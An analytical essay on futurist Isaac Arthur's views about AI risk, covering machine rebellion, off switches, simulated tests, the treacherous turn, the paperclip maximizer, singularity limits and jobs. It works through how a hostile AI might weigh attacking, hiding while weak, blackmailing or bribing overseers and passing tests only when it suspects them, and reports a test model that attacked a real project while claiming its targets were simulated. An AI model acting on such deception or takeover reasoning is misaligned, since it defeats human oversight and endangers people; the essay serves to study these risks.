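# Isaac Arthur on AI risk and his place in popular futurism

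## Isaac Arthur, his channel and the ideas about AI it discusses

Isaac Arthur is an American science communicator who writes and narrates Science and Futurism with Isaac Arthur (SFIA), a YouTube channel and podcast about humanity's long-run future. Most episodes concern space, but Arthur has also covered artificial intelligence since at least 2016. He thinks machines could become dangerous without being conscious or especially clever. He finds it hard to believe the film scenario in which a computer wakes up, decides that people are its enemy and attacks. He expects humans and intelligent machines to find some way of living together. His recent work has a similar tone. *Don't Panic* (Arthur, 2026) offers a calmer look at AI than the headlines do.

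Arthur comes to AI from outside the field. He earned a physics degree at Kent State University in Ohio, where, according to the National Space Society, he graduated at the top of his class. He served in the US Army from 2003 to 2010 and has sat on his county's board of elections since 2015.

The National Space Society, a nonprofit that campaigns for people to live and work beyond the Earth, gave Arthur an award in 2020 for his work in educational media and elected him president in March 2023. He still holds the post as of December 2026. According to the society's *NSS Leadership*, its board chooses officers for unpaid two-year terms, so he is presumably well into a second term. The job gives him standing in space advocacy but no particular authority on AI.

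He has produced SFIA since 2014, according to The Org's profile *Isaac Arthur*. A new episode comes out every Thursday and usually lasts about half an hour, though some run twice as long. By 2023 there were more than 500. The October 2025 entries in LanguaTalk's podcast list *Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur* include a second weekly release on Sundays. Arthur works from a script, and the official SFIA page for his best-documented AI episode, *Machine Rebellion* (2017), lists sixteen script editors. An episode is therefore closer to an essay read aloud than to a conversation, so it seems fair to hold him to his wording.

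### Known science and long horizons

On the YouTube page for his channel, Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur, Arthur says he aims to explore technologies far beyond present ones while keeping everything "inside the bounds of known science or major theories". He takes an idea the audience already knows, often from a novel or film, and asks what physics, economics and ordinary human behaviour would allow over centuries or longer. His biography in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* lists thermodynamics, economics and science fiction among his usual angles.

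Arthur also draws on popular stories to discuss AI because, as he explains in *Machine rebellion* (2021), an unofficial transcript of the 2017 episode, nobody has any other examples of a machine rebellion. He then checks whether one of these plots would work. In the *Terminator* films, the military computer Skynet launches nuclear missiles when its operators try to shut it off. Arthur compares the time it takes to switch off a computer with a missile's flight time and concludes that Skynet's plan should fail.

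This is a good way to reject bad stories but a weaker test of risk, because a film plot can fail through a screenwriter's carelessness, and a real hazard need not share the flaw. Arthur partly concedes this when he calls the Skynet scenario a convenient setup for a film about people fighting robots, but he replies that nearly all the similar stories he can think of depend on something equally improbable. The strength of his case therefore depends largely on how he handles the scenarios from philosophers and AI researchers, which were not written to serve a plot.

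The channel's first episodes, as listed in Episode Calendar's *Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur*, deal with megastructures (artificial objects at least as large as worlds) and the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why so large and old a universe shows no sign of aliens. AI now shares one of the channel's ten series with cyborgs, androids and transhumanism (the use of technology to alter human beings). The other nine cover subjects such as interstellar warfare, alien civilizations and life at the end of time. In autumn 2025, an episode on making AI safe came out next to one on abandoned space colonies.

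Some of the AI episodes listed on the Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur website cover subjects close to everyday life, such as automated courts, self-driving cars, military robots and unemployment. Another covers "hegemonizing swarms", self-replicating machines that turn all the matter they can reach into more of themselves. There is also an episode about whether aliens or AI would make the worse enemy, and one about ancient machines that may have outlived their makers and still be somewhere in the galaxy.

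Arthur asks different questions about AI because he covers it alongside these subjects. One Thursday in March 2026, according to the podcast feed on Pipes, he discussed whether failed stars could power civilizations for trillions of years. On that scale, what a mind that never ages would want, and what it would do with ten thousand years, matters much more than whether a machine cleverer than any human arrives in 2030 or 2130. A view across millennia gives little help to governments and AI companies, which must decide what to do about the next model.

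Arthur's long view also lets him apply the Fermi paradox to AI. In *Machine rebellion*, he reasons that a machine that cannot die of old age and can always add to itself can never have too many supplies, so its obvious path to survival is to gather every resource within reach. Yet nobody sees this happening anywhere in the sky, so either no such intelligence exists yet, or some exist and have chosen restraint. A new AI cannot tell which, and if it exterminated its makers, a much older and stronger intelligence might see it as a threat.

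How far this should restrain a machine depends on how likely it thinks the second possibility is. An AI that concluded the galaxy was empty would have nobody to fear, and Arthur accepts that an AI might conclude this. He has returned to the connection repeatedly. A May 2025 episode in LanguaTalk's list connects alien watchdogs and AI custodians to the Fermi paradox, and *After the Singularity* (Arthur, 2025) has a chapter on the paradox.

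### The terms he uses

The historian Bess (2020) points out in *Plan B for strong AI* that people know from experience what a nuclear weapon does to a city and what it means for influenza to kill fifty million people, but nobody has experience of a superintelligent machine. The debate therefore relies on thought experiments and educated guesses, and it has developed a vocabulary for them.

A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, even if it beats every grandmaster. It would qualify if it could also out-argue the best lawyers and design better engines than the best engineers. *The Newbie's Guide to Navigating AI Futures*, which takes most of its definitions from the physicist Max Tegmark, makes the same distinction between narrow intelligence, which covers a few goals, and general intelligence,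 which covers virtually any goal and includes the ability to learn.

One way such a machine might arrive suddenly is through an *intelligence explosion*, in which an AI becomes good enough at AI research to design a better successor, which then designs a better one still, and so on. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns fits within two years, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... never exceeds two. But if the problems get harder as fast as the designers improve, each redesign takes a year and progress stays steady.

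The *technological singularity* is a hypothetical point at which technical progress, usually driven by AI, becomes too fast for people to predict or control. For instance, a new product might become obsolete before the company could build the factory to make it. The term is used loosely, and *The Newbie's Guide* defines it as self-improvement leading rapidly to superintelligence, which makes it almost a synonym for the intelligence explosion. The two are worth distinguishing because the singularity is a state of affairs, which the explosion or possibly some other mechanism could bring about.

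*Alignment* means making an AI pursue the goals its makers or users intend. It can fail even when the AI has no malice. One of Arthur's examples uses the robots from Isaac Asimov's fiction, which have built-in laws requiring them to protect and obey people. These robots might put everyone in pods and feed them pleasant simulations, because a person in a pod is easy to keep safe. They would be following their instructions, but hardly anyone who wrote those instructions would have wanted this result.

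The *paperclip maximizer*, usually associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known thought experiment about such a failure. In Arthur's telling, a factory builds an AI whose only motive is to make paperclips and lets it learn new ways of making them. Eventually it turns the whole galaxy, people included, into paperclips or the machinery for producing them. The AI has no feelings about people, and might even leave them alive if they agreed to make paperclips.

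Arthur adds that this machine would try to survive, but only so that it could make more paperclips. This is an example of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and survival. A machine built to cure cancer would have the same reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not cure anyone without power. The Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur website introduces his episode on the paperclip maximizer as an illustration of this idea. He also imagines the paperclip machine at war with a terraforming machine from Alastair Reynolds's novels, which is meant to turn everything into habitats for life. They fight because they need the same matter, not because they disagree about values.

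An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The influenza that Bess mentions was an enormous catastrophe, but it does not meet this definition because humanity recovered. An asteroid that killed everyone would qualify. So would a future in which people lived permanently as the pets of their machines, an outcome Arthur notes as a staple of fiction, because humanity would survive but lose its prospects.

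*Machine rebellion* is Arthur's own term, which he chose over "AI rebellion" because it covers any machines that act against their makers, whether or not they are conscious or superintelligent. His example reverses the ending of the film *Elysium*, in which the hero reprograms a supervisory computer to count the poor as citizens. If somebody instead removed a large group of people from the list of citizens, the system would expel or kill them without needing to understand what it was doing. Unlike several of the other terms, which assume a very capable AI, machine rebellion applies even to quite ordinary software. This is one reason Arthur can doubt the takeover story and still take dangerous machines seriously.

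### The written record

Arthur has recorded hundreds of hours of material, but very little of it is publicly available in writing. For most of the AI episodes, the written record is an official web page with a title, a date, a description of a few sentences and the credits. Recent pages also list the chapters with their starting times.

Such a page is good evidence of when Arthur took up a subject and roughly how he divided it, but poor evidence of what he concluded. The chapters of his *After the Singularity* include four scenarios, among them an AI utopia and an AI wasteland, each lasting between 73 and 98 seconds. These details don't show which one he considers most likely. Nearly fourteen minutes of *Don't Panic*, which runs for just over an hour, are about why everyone is panicking, but the chapter list does not show how many of those fears he shares. The descriptions are also there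 to attract viewers, so a reassuring title should be treated mainly as a sign of tone.

Partial transcripts and machine-written summaries of some other episodes circulate. A summary may report Arthur's view correctly, but nobody should quote its wording as his.

The exception is the 2017 episode on machine rebellion, which survives in a nearly complete transcript. A science-fiction blog reposted the text unofficially in May 2021. Words run together in places, and the transcript breaks off near the end, just after Arthur remarks that the definition of "human" may need some expanding. It is still the only place where a reader can follow one of his arguments about AI from premise to conclusion and see which objections he thought worth answering.

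The episode is also old: Arthur released it on 30 November 2017, exactly five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. As late as February 2020, the description on Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur's *Coexistence of Humans & AI* (2020) called AI "still limited to only the most simplistic computers and robots", but by May 2026 Arthur was starting from the premise that AI is changing the world. The 2017 argument's points about strategy, such as what a machine bent on survival should fear, have aged little. Other parts of it are predictions about people. Arthur thought a group of experts with every reason to worry about a rebellious machine was very unlikely to overlook all the obvious safeguards, and evidence has since emerged on whether he was right.

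## Would an intelligent machine turn on its makers?

In *Machine rebellion*, Arthur tries to separate the valid fears about AI from those that, according to the official description, "might not be cause for alarm". He spends most of the episode on a scenario in which a newly conscious machine, far smarter than any human and determined to survive, decides to wipe people out. He argues that its makers would probably notice such a machine and would have fitted it with safeguards. Even if they did neither, he thinks the machine would have good reasons not to attack. This last claim matters most, because those reasons are supposed to protect people when the engineers have failed.

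### The engineers and their safeguards

Arthur says that stories about machine rebellion need an accident, because inventing an AI probably takes a fairly large and fairly sane group of people, who would hardly set out to exterminate humanity. In these stories, the engineers fail to realise that the machine is conscious, or they know it is conscious but miss its malice, or they see the malice but think they can control the machine. In *Machine rebellion*, Arthur compares an AI that nobody notices to Bigfoot strolling around a convention of Bigfoot enthusiasts. He admits that this could happen, since the enthusiasts might take Bigfoot for somebody in a costume, and AI researchers might distrust a discovery because they had wanted so much to make it. But he finds it hard to believe of people who know all the stories about rebellious machines and think things through for a living.

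Unlike Bigfoot, however, a hostile goal is hard to recognise by looking. Engineers can watch what a modern AI does, but whatever goals it has lie in an enormous set of learned numbers that nobody can yet read reliably. An AI that is trying to be helpful may give the same answers as one that is only trying to look helpful. Engineers will be able to tell that their machine has become clever, but their expertise is less useful for finding out its goals.

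Arthur next claims that the designers would add simple safeguards. Even people who trusted a computer to run a country's missiles would have to worry about viruses, so they would fit a manual off switch. His case against Skynet's missile launch relies on such a switch, which he expects to work within about a second, or a minute if two people must turn separate keys. He grants that individuals make stupid mistakes all the time, but he doubts that a whole group would leave out every one of many precautions when any one would have been enough.

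This argument is persuasive if the precautions fail independently. With ten safeguards and a one-in-ten chance of forgetting each, the chance of forgetting all ten is one in ten billion. But a single decision can remove several at once, for example when a company is in a hurry or a customer wants the machine to work without interruptions. Somebody also has to decide to press the off switch, and nobody has a reason to while the machine seems to be doing a good job. Skynet is also a poor model because one switch can turn it off, whereas a modern AI model runs as many copies in many data centres.

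### What the machine cannot know

Arthur then supposes that the machine has arisen anyway and that its safeguards look feeble. Unlike a chess player, a machine planning a war cannot see the whole board. It sees only what its sensors and records show, and its opponent may break the rules, as a losing chess player can by hitting the winner with the clock. Anything clever enough to plan the attack should be clever enough to realise this. If its security looks like the work of idiots, the machine ought to wonder how idiots managed to build it, and whether there is a second, better layer that it has not found.

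The machine should also doubt that the world around it is real. It knows that people can build intelligent machines, that they worry about what such machines might do, and that they designed all its senses. It can work out that a cautious engineer would test a new AI in a simulated world first, so it would suspect that an easy escape route or sudden control of a nuclear arsenal was bait. Arthur adds that a test of the machine's ethics might well continue, however many temptations it resisted, until it had voluntarily given up the ability to kill everyone.

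A machine that turned on humans would face the winners of four billion years of evolution, who outnumber it by seven billion to one on Arthur's 2017 figure and have committed genocide before. Humans have also invented punishments worse than death, so if the machine lost, it could be destroyed or made to suffer.

Arthur lists three main options for the machine: attack, pretend not to be conscious while it learns more, or start a conversation and ask to live. He also suggests that it could go into exile or work with people for mutual benefit. It could design a fusion reactor and offer the encrypted plans in exchange for its freedom, with the plans set to erase themselves unless it keeps sending a code. It could also blackmail its overseers, or bribe them with secrets about their enemies. Blackmail is hostile, but a machine that tried it and failed would be more likely to survive than one that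 tried and failed to exterminate humanity.

A common reply is that surviving humans will always pose some threat, even if it is only one in a million, so a logical machine should kill them as soon as that is the smaller risk. Arthur answers that the machine cannot know that it is smaller. Its estimate includes only the dangers it is aware of, and genocide might provoke somebody it has never met, such as the engineers outside the simulation or the older alien minds that he infers from the Fermi paradox. He thinks that even a machine that rated its chances better in war than in peace should not rush into genocide.

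This is a good answer to the claim that extermination is obviously the logical choice. It does not show that extermination is always illogical, because peace has hidden dangers too. People might be planning to switch the machine off next week, or they might be about to build a stronger rival. Since the machine faces unknown risks in both war and peace, its choice depends on how large those risks are.

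### When the machine would attack

Arthur gives no probabilities, but some made-up ones show how his argument works. Say that an attack succeeds 95% of the time if there is no hidden safeguard and always fails if there is one, while coexistence gives the machine an 80% chance of survival. If *h* is the chance of a hidden safeguard, the machine's chance of surviving an attack is:

0.95 × (1 − *h*)

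When *h* is 30%, this comes to 66.5%, so the machine waits. When *h* is 5%, it comes to about 90%, so the machine attacks. The two choices are equally good when *h* is about 16%.

Arthur's point about fates worse than death makes the machine more cautious. If survival scores 1, destruction scores 0 and capture by a hidden safeguard scores −1, an attack is worth 0.95 × (1 − *h*) − *h*, where *h* is the chance of capture. The machine now attacks only if it estimates *h* at below about 8%.

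In either version, the argument holds only while the machine is in doubt. The machine is restrained by fear of something it cannot see, not by care for people, and each discovery that its world is real and its guards are few makes it less afraid. To preserve this protection, engineers would have to keep the machine uncertain for as long as it runs, even as it gets better at finding things out.

### Machines that hide

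Arthur counts playing possum among the alternatives to an attack, but an AI that does this may only be delaying one. In what Bostrom calls the *treacherous turn*, an AI behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise switch it off or change it, and attacks once it is strong enough to win.

Hiding could be attractive under the same made-up numbers. The chance of a hidden safeguard is still 30%, and a machine that hides is assumed to run a 10% risk that people will discover and destroy it. Otherwise, it learns for certain whether the safeguard exists. It then attacks if there is no safeguard, with a 95% chance of survival, and coexists if there is one, with an 80% chance. Its overall chance of survival is 0.9 × (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80), or about 81%, slightly better than the 80% it would get by coexisting from the start. A machine that hides ends up attacking in 63% of cases.

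If closer monitoring raised the risk of discovery above about 12%, the machine would do better to coexist openly. Gradual progress would also help, because the first machines to try deceiving people should be bad at it, and engineers who caught them would learn what to look for. An intelligence explosion might not leave engineers time to learn this.

Arthur considers a machine that wins people's trust in order to betray them. He asks why it would bother, since people who trust it completely are no longer a realistic danger to it, and killing them could still end the simulation or bring an alien fleet to the solar system. This argument works if the machine wants only to be safe, but it is less reassuring if the machine wants something that people are using, such as land or electricity.

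The doubt that restrains the machine also makes it harder to test. Arthur says putting an AI in a simulation and watching what it does seems the best way to develop a real one. But if his argument is right, a dangerous AI that suspects it is in a simulation will behave well. If half of all new AIs were treacherous, 95% of those suspected the test and passed it, and all the trustworthy ones passed, then an AI that passed would still have a 49% chance of being treacherous, so the engineers would have learned almost nothing.

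Arthur expects the possibility of a simulation to make a machine careful, but it can just as easily serve as an excuse to behave badly, because nobody gets hurt in a simulation. During a July 2026 test by the British government's AI Security Institute, a model tried to attack a real software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) covers the incident, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often justified the attack by stating, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. The incident also weakens Arthur's case about safeguards, since the testers specialised in dangerous AI and the model still reached strangers outside the test.

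### Machines that want something else

Arthur's cautious machine puts survival above everything. He chose that motive because he was responding to the Skynet scenario, and he says a paperclip maximizer has other priorities. Part of his deterrent still applies to such a machine, because it cannot make more paperclips if it gets itself destroyed.

But a paperclip maximizer would gamble where Skynet would not. With a 30% chance of a hidden safeguard, it has a 66.5% chance of surviving if it attacks and an 80% chance if it coexists. Attacking would still produce more paperclips on average if victory let it make more than about 1.2 times as many as peace would, and a conquered planet would supply far more than that. If victory multiplied its output by a thousand, it would hold back only if it thought a hidden safeguard was more than 99.9% likely. A machine with a modest goal, such as filling one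 order of paperclips, would have much less to gain from a war. The strength of Arthur's deterrent therefore depends on what the machine wants and how much of it would be enough.

Two years later, *The Paperclip Maximizer* (Arthur and Warburton, 2019) returned to this machine to explain how instrumental convergence can make very different machines behave alike. The episode's description calls the idea very important in preparing for automation and machine minds, but does not cover how Arthur thinks people should prepare.

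In 2017 he had stressed the difference in motives. He thought a paperclip maximizer only superficially resembled the Borg, the cyborgs in *Star Trek* who forcibly absorb other species, because the Borg want much the same things as living creatures do. The two points are compatible, and together they mean that a machine's goals are hard to infer from its conduct, since one that stockpiles resources and guards its power supply could have almost any goal. Nearly any goal would also give it a reason to hide while it was weak, so the treacherous turn does not require a machine that values its own life.

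### The dangers Arthur grants

Arthur suggests that a rebellion might start more easily with machines less intelligent than people. Robots built to mine titanium might defect to a company with better deposits. Or they might notice that people value gold more, decide they should be mining gold, and attack the gold-mining robots along with any human who got in the way.

He worries more about where such motives come from. He describes three routes to AI: letting a machine learn everything for itself, programming it completely, or copying a human mind. He says most real AIs would combine them. He thinks total self-learning is the most dangerous because it could produce behaviour that looks crazy but follows logically from a motive no human shares. Living things have fairly predictable motives, even when they behave as strangely as a male spider that dances for a mate and then gets eaten. An AI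 made by humans could therefore be stranger than real aliens, who presumably evolved.

Today's leading models are built mainly by learning. Developers train them on huge amounts of data rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. An October 2025 episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, described AI systems as "grown" rather than "crafted". The industry has therefore mostly taken the route that Arthur ranks as the riskiest of his three.

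AI development has not followed that route in its pure form, because the data consists largely of things people have written. In an interview published by the University of Manitoba (2026), David Gerhard says that AI has learned from all the information people have available. Arthur thought a self-learning machine would take the lazy path and study what humans already knew, and he saw no reason why it would read the astronomy and skip the ethics and poetry. He also expected any high intelligence to develop something like emotions, perhaps close to human ones. He was right that machines would learn from human writing, but a model can learn to predict what a kind person would write without becoming kind.

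Arthur also accepts that badly defined goals are dangerous. He mentions a people in the television series *Babylon 5* who, after repeated invasions, build a living weapon to kill aliens, but define "alien" so poorly that it exterminates them as well. In an Asimov story, a manufacturer adjusts its robots' laws so that they can recognise legitimate authority, and the robots conclude that they are human and have the best claim to obedience. Arthur imagines a machine that protects humans and identifies them by their DNA. It might kill anyone whose mutations fell outside the approved range, or kill people's pets because pets always pose some risk to their owners. He rejects this reasoning about small threats for a superintelligence, but the guard machine could act on it because nobody designed it to worry about hidden safeguards or simulated worlds.

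In these examples, the machine followed a bad instruction. The paperclip story can also illustrate a different failure. The entry *paperclip maximizer* on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, traces the idea to conversations between Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky around 2003. In the version originally intended, people gave the AI some other goal, but its internal processes settled on one that seems completely arbitrary to humans. Defining the goal more carefully would not prevent this, because the machine never adopted the goal its makers defined. This is the harder problem for models built by learning, and it fits Arthur's fear of self-learning machines better than his stories about bad definitions do.

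A machine needs no motives of its own if a person supplies them. In Arthur's reversed *Elysium*, somebody edits the list of citizens and a system with no awareness acts on the change. He adds that an infection could corrupt such a system by accident as well as on purpose. Neither half of his reassurance applies here. Doubt cannot restrain a machine that does not weigh its chances, and the person with access to the off switch may be the one who gave the order. Arthur points out that rebels could also program robots to value freedom and send them against an oppressive government, in which case the machine rebellion would help the people.

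## How fast AI will advance and how people could live with it

How long people have to prepare for dangerous machines depends on how fast AI improves. Arthur has made at least three episodes about the technological singularity, and the surviving written material from them suggests that he considers it neither certain nor unlimited. He has also made episodes about how people and intelligent machines might share a society. In a 2022 interview with Human Progress, a podcast about long-run improvements in living standards, he talks at length about prediction, jobs and everyday uses of AI, which covers some of what the written material leaves out.

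### Will progress run away?

The earliest of the three episodes, Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur's *Technological Singularity* (2016), covers some misconceptions about the idea that ever faster processors will eventually produce a "super-mind". A faster processor runs the same program in less time. A chess program on a computer a thousand times as fast will play better chess, but it still can't drive a car. Progress also requires better programs, which may not arrive as regularly as faster chips have.

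A later episode on the website of Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur is titled *Is a Technological Singularity Inevitable?* Arthur's answer is probably no. He told Human Progress that inevitability is for the laws of thermodynamics, "and maybe not even then". He was talking about whether progress in general will continue, but the same reasoning seems to apply to the singularity. He also said that nobody can predict what lies beyond a singularity, but that people's basic motives would stay the same "as long as humans are in the game", which is reassuring only if humans are still making the decisions.

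In *After the Singularity*, Arthur spends about five minutes on possible limits and roadblocks before turning to what might follow. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more detailed case for such roadblocks. He disputes the claim, as described in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, that AI would take years or months at most to become many times more intelligent than the cleverest human. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence than anyone has offered.

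One of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. Whether this would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly they get harder. Suppose again that the first redesign takes a year and each new AI works twice as fast as the last. If each redesign needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, any number of them would still fit within four years. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows down.

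Thorstad also argues that extra computing power improves performance less than people tend to assume. An Effective Altruism Forum summary of his paper lists chess, Go, protein folding and the prediction of weather and oil reserves as areas where exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains. The number of transistors on a circuit has risen 33-million-fold in 50 years, but computers have not become 33 million times as intelligent. That growth amounts to about 25 doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of ability, ability has risen by only 25 equal steps.

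This supports the distinction between speed and intelligence, but a linear gain can still be large. Under the usual chess rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points as the opponent, and a player rated 800 above should score about a hundred times as many. Equal increases in rating multiply the player's advantage, and that advantage is what would count in a conflict between people and machines.

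The philosopher David Chalmers offers a different argument for expecting rapid progress. According to the forum *Summary*, he points out that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design. Alan Turing was only somewhat cleverer than the average person, but he helped to invent the computer. Perhaps an AI slightly better than its makers could design something far better than itself. However, Turing worked when the basic ideas of computing were still undiscovered, so his success may have depended on easy ideas that later designers won't have.

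Physical limits could also slow an intelligence explosion while still leaving progress fast. A new AI needs chips, electricity and time for training and tests. If these meant that each redesign took at least three months, however clever the designer is, there could be at most four redesigns a year. But four redesigns that each doubled the speed of research would still make it sixteen times faster in a year. Governments would find it very hard to keep up with that pace, even though it is not a runaway singularity.

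### What limits would protect people from

Later in *After the Singularity*, Arthur has a chapter on why "even godlike minds might struggle". Weather forecasting shows one way they could. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A superintelligence would therefore be little better than a human forecaster at predicting next year's weather.

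This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could do anything it liked, but a weaker reason to feel safe. To defeat people, a machine only has to plan and act better than they do, and both sides face the same unpredictable conditions, such as the weather.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which the research organisation Forethought published in March 2025, looks at what rapid AI progress would do to society. It describes possible benefits, such as much longer healthy lives and enough wealth to give everyone a billionaire's lifestyle. It also lists challenges besides a takeover by misaligned AI. People who control a superintelligence might seize power, or AI might help to develop new bioweapons and drone swarms.

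These dangers make Arthur's limits less reassuring. A dictator could still use a superintelligence that has to obey the laws of physics, and designing a new virus doesn't require a mind beyond human comprehension. But Forethought's concern about human takeover fits Arthur's example of the edited list of citizens.

Arthur's account of technological change also gives a reason to expect sudden acceleration. He told Human Progress that once people believe a technology is coming, progress snowballs because they throw all their energy into it. His example is the home computer, which went from a curiosity in the early 1980s to something every house would have by the time of Windows 95. If he is right, enthusiasm and investment could make AI advance very quickly even if it never learns to improve itself.

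### Four possible outcomes

The four scenarios in Arthur's *After the Singularity* are an AI utopia, a digital heaven, an AI wasteland and a hybrid civilization. He discussed ideas close to three of them with Human Progress.

Discussing utopia, Arthur said that a society would be fortunate if its biggest problem was finding something for people to do. He admitted that he didn't know how to deal with a population that had grown up as "spoiled brats", and he was willing to leave that problem to the future. But he pointed out that many people who grow up in comfort become wise or self-sacrificing.

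A digital heaven presumably means people live inside a computer simulation. Arthur said a whole life in virtual reality sounds horrifying, then asked why it should. The inhabitants might do scientific research and talk to each other, fully aware of the world outside. Some of their shared worlds might grow into something like virtual nations. He doubted living this way would usually be healthy, but he didn't want people to assume it would always be bad. A more serious worry is that the inhabitants would depend completely on whoever ran the computers, which after a singularity might be a machine.

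Arthur also expects people to carry machines inside their bodies, which would be one route to a hybrid civilization. He imagines tiny robots forming something like an extra organ system that would repair the body, monitor its health and store photographs. He said that people already carry vast numbers of bacteria, and that he would rather have carefully designed robots with a warranty. Merging could give people and machines shared interests, but only if people kept control of what was inside them. A government that could reprogram its citizens' implants would have more power over them than any government has had before.

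The AI wasteland is relevant to the Fermi paradox. We see no signs of alien civilizations, which is some evidence that machines don't often destroy their makers and then spread through the galaxy. But we would also see nothing if machines destroyed their makers and then broke down or stayed at home.

### Control and slavery

In his February 2020 episode *Coexistence of Humans & AI*, Arthur says that the smarter a machine is, the more people will want to control it, and the more that control will resemble slavery. A thermostat doesn't need guarding, and people can switch it off without wronging it. A superintelligence could do enormous harm if people set it free, but it might also have a strong claim to freedom.

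The dilemma assumes that intelligence comes with some kind of inner life. Locking up a very capable machine wrongs nobody if it feels nothing and wants nothing for itself, while people might owe decent treatment to a simple machine that can suffer, even though it poses no danger. Arthur can't easily separate intelligence from inner life, because he expected any high intelligence to develop something like emotions.

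People could avoid much of the problem by building machines no cleverer than their jobs require. A robot that mines titanium doesn't need to understand politics or form views on how it is treated. But people would lose whatever a cleverer machine could have done, and competitors might not accept the same limit. Building such limited machines would also go against current industry practice. The leading AI companies sell general models that can do thousands of different jobs, so a model bought for help with spreadsheets can also write computer viruses.

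Another option is to build a machine that wants to serve. If alignment worked perfectly, people wouldn't need to force the machine to do anything, but they would still have chosen its desires for their own benefit. While discussing designer babies with Human Progress, Arthur asked whether such problems are truly new or "just a new flavor". He pointed out that people have bred crops and animals for centuries, and he left open whether they were right to. Dogs bred for herding seem to enjoy it, and they are perhaps the closest precedent for a machine that enjoys its work, although a dog can't ask its owner why it has these desires.

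People and machines could also strike a bargain. Arthur suggested in 2017 that a machine might offer the plans for a fusion reactor in exchange for its freedom. Each side would have to trust the other to keep its word, which is difficult when people can delete the machine, or if the machine grows so powerful that it no longer needs anything from them.

Society would need new laws even if the machines were trustworthy. If each machine could vote, a program that made a million copies of itself would have a million votes. A society could deny machines the vote and still give them protections, such as a right not to be deleted without a hearing, but it would then have to decide whether every copy had that right.

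Arthur returned to cooperation in *Human-Machine Teaming* (2021), named after the term engineers and military planners use for people and machines sharing a task. People would probably need both this kind of cooperation and cooperation between governments, because a country might reach a fair settlement with its own machines and still face a dangerous machine built by another country.

### Don't Panic

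*Don't Panic*, from May 2026, is Arthur's latest long statement on AI. He spends more than 23 minutes introducing the topic and explaining what people mean by "AI" and how it works before he asks why everyone is panicking. He then covers AI as "invisible infrastructure", the economic shock and the real limits of AI. A chapter called "Abolish Everything" is a one-minute promotion for another show.

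The explanation of how AI works takes about ten minutes and is presented as a look "inside the black box", meaning a device whose inner workings nobody can see. That description suits modern AI well but is harder to reconcile with Arthur's 2017 argument that expert engineers would probably notice a machine's malice.

Infrastructure becomes invisible when people rely on it without thinking about it, as they do with electricity until there is a power cut. If AI became part of hospitals, banks and power grids in this way, the off switch that Arthur counted on in 2017 would be much harder to use. Switching off a system that schedules a country's ambulances could kill people, whereas switching off an experimental machine only ends an experiment. The ambulance system's operators would therefore hesitate even if they suspected that something was wrong.

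Arthur's examples in the Human Progress interview show how AI could become this useful. An AI might detect someone's asthma from years of heart and breathing data before the person knows about it. If someone had an infection, it might work out that they had caught it three to six hours earlier, identify who had been within ten feet of them, and query those people's phones about symptoms. It could also blur each stranger in a photograph until that person agreed to appear. Arthur said the hard part would be keeping such tools under people's control and preventing their use for oppression. Location records used to trace an infection could also be used to identify everyone who attended a protest.

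Arthur stays calm without ignoring such problems. In the interview, he discussed the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail at the start of 2000. He said it was a real problem, and that disasters like this may not happen because people exaggerated them, worked hard to prevent them, or got lucky. So people can avoid panic and still spend a great deal on AI safety. But if they relax because earlier disasters never came, they may stop doing the work that prevented them.

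The chapter on the real limits of AI raises a different difficulty, because limits on present systems can disappear quickly, which makes it risky to take comfort from what AI can't do yet. A superintelligence will never send a signal faster than light, but a model that fails at a task this year may manage it next year.

Arthur's general optimism is hard to check against events because he attaches no dates or percentages to it. When Human Progress asked how confident he was in his predictions for the next century, he answered "Not at all" and joked that his business card should say he was right 51% of the time.

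### Which jobs go first

Arthur made a fairly clear prediction about AI and work in November 2017, when he told the technology news site TechRepublic that machines would replace white-collar jobs before blue-collar ones. He repeated the point to Human Progress and gave a historical reason, saying that the first people to lose their jobs to computers were themselves called "computers" because they did calculations for a living.

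Arthur wasn't alone in making this prediction, which went against the popular image of robots in factories. Ten months before the TechRepublic interview, Joshi (2017) reported in *For white-collar staff, AI threatens new workplace revolution* that AI could threaten millions of white-collar workers. He suggested that data entry workers might want to retrain as plumbers or in a more specialised field.

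Arthur was right that AI would reach office work first, at least for the systems that have spread since ChatGPT. These mostly handle text, figures and computer code, as office workers do. That doesn't settle whether office workers will lose their jobs first. The futures magazine Farsight quotes a 2025 warning by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Amodei's warning agrees with Arthur's forecast but can't confirm it, because it is a forecast too.

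AI can take over a task without taking over the whole job. If AI writes most of the code, people still have to decide what to build and check that it works, so a company may keep its programmers. It may also decide it needs fewer of them.

Manual jobs could be less secure than Arthur's forecast suggests if another of his ideas is realized. He told Human Progress that homes might have a robot that a repairer on the other side of the world could control. A plumber is hard to replace partly because somebody has to be in the house. With such a robot, local plumbers would compete with plumbers everywhere, and machines might learn the job from recordings of each repair.

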